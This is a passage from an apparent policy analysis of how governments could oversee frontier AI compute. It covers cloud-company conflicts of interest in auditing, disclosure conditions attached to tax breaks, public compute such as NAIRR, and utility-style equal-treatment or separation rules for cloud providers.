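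A cloud company may also own part of the customer it has to check, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Under that rule, none of the three cloud companies could audit its main AI partner. Cloud companies are better placed to give a regulator billing records than to judge whether a customer's work is safe.

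### Attaching conditions to public help

Governments could make disclosure a condition of help they already give. A state that exempts servers from a 6 percent sales tax gives up about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, and could ask for a cluster report in return. The federal government could ask for the same report when it leases land. Senator Mark Warner's tax bill would similarly tie tax benefits to efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

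Conditions on public help would apply only to companies that want it. Microsoft has said it will not seek local tax breaks, and a company can move to a state with fewer demands. Few state tax offices employ anyone who could check a claim about chips. Federal conditions would avoid competition between states, but attaching one to a general tax deduction would require an act of Congress. Lawmakers willing to pass that act could instead require the report from every company.

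### Public compute

Governments could also provide compute themselves. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, began as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. If none of that went to staff or electricity, it would buy 84,000 H100e at Abilene's cost of about $31,000 each, or about 8 percent of Abilene's computing capacity.

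The pilot is much smaller. It draws on federal supercomputers that scientists in other fields also use, and on donations that included $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. Those two gifts would pay for about 1,600 H100e, less than 0.2 percent of Abilene's total. California's version, CalCompute, is at an even earlier stage. SB 53 set up a consortium to design a framework for it (California Legislature, 2025) but did not buy any chips.

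A public cluster can be useful without matching a commercial site. With 84,000 H100e at 40 percent utilization, a fully funded NAIRR could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if nobody else were using it. That would be enough for independent researchers to test claims about how large models behave. Critics can fairly object that officials would have to choose which projects get the machines, that the hardware would age quickly, and that most of the money would go to Nvidia or a cloud company. Public compute could improve outside research but would do little to change who controls frontier AI.

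### Regulating compute like a utility

The most far-reaching remedies are utility-style rules. These would require a cloud company to publish its prices and serve similar customers on equal terms, and would let a regulator examine how it divided scarce chips. They would address the fear that cloud companies favor their own AI teams or the developers they have invested in. They would also produce the allocation records that an antitrust authority now has to demand.

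Full price regulation is less promising than equal-treatment rules. Electricity regulators set rates for equipment that lasts decades, but AI servers last about six years and new chips quickly make old prices obsolete. A regulator that set prices too low would discourage construction during a shortage. Guaranteed returns would reward owners for overbuilding, as they can at electric utilities. Equal-treatment rules avoid most of these problems, but regulators would still have to decide when two customers are similar. A developer that signs a ten-year contract, for example, can reasonably expect a better deal than a startup.

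Separation would go further and prevent a company that rents out compute from developing its own leading models. Congress set a precedent in 1906 when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could deny rival mines the cars they needed. A cloud company with no models and no shares in a developer would have less reason to favor one customer and would be a more credible source of information about all of them.

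Separation would be hardest for Google, because it designs its chips and models together and rents out the same hardware. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models and, under a strict version, their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers still need outside money, so a sudden ban could weaken them. Separation would not add any chips to the market, and the lawsuits would probably last for years. It would barely affect Meta, which has no large cloud business to split off.
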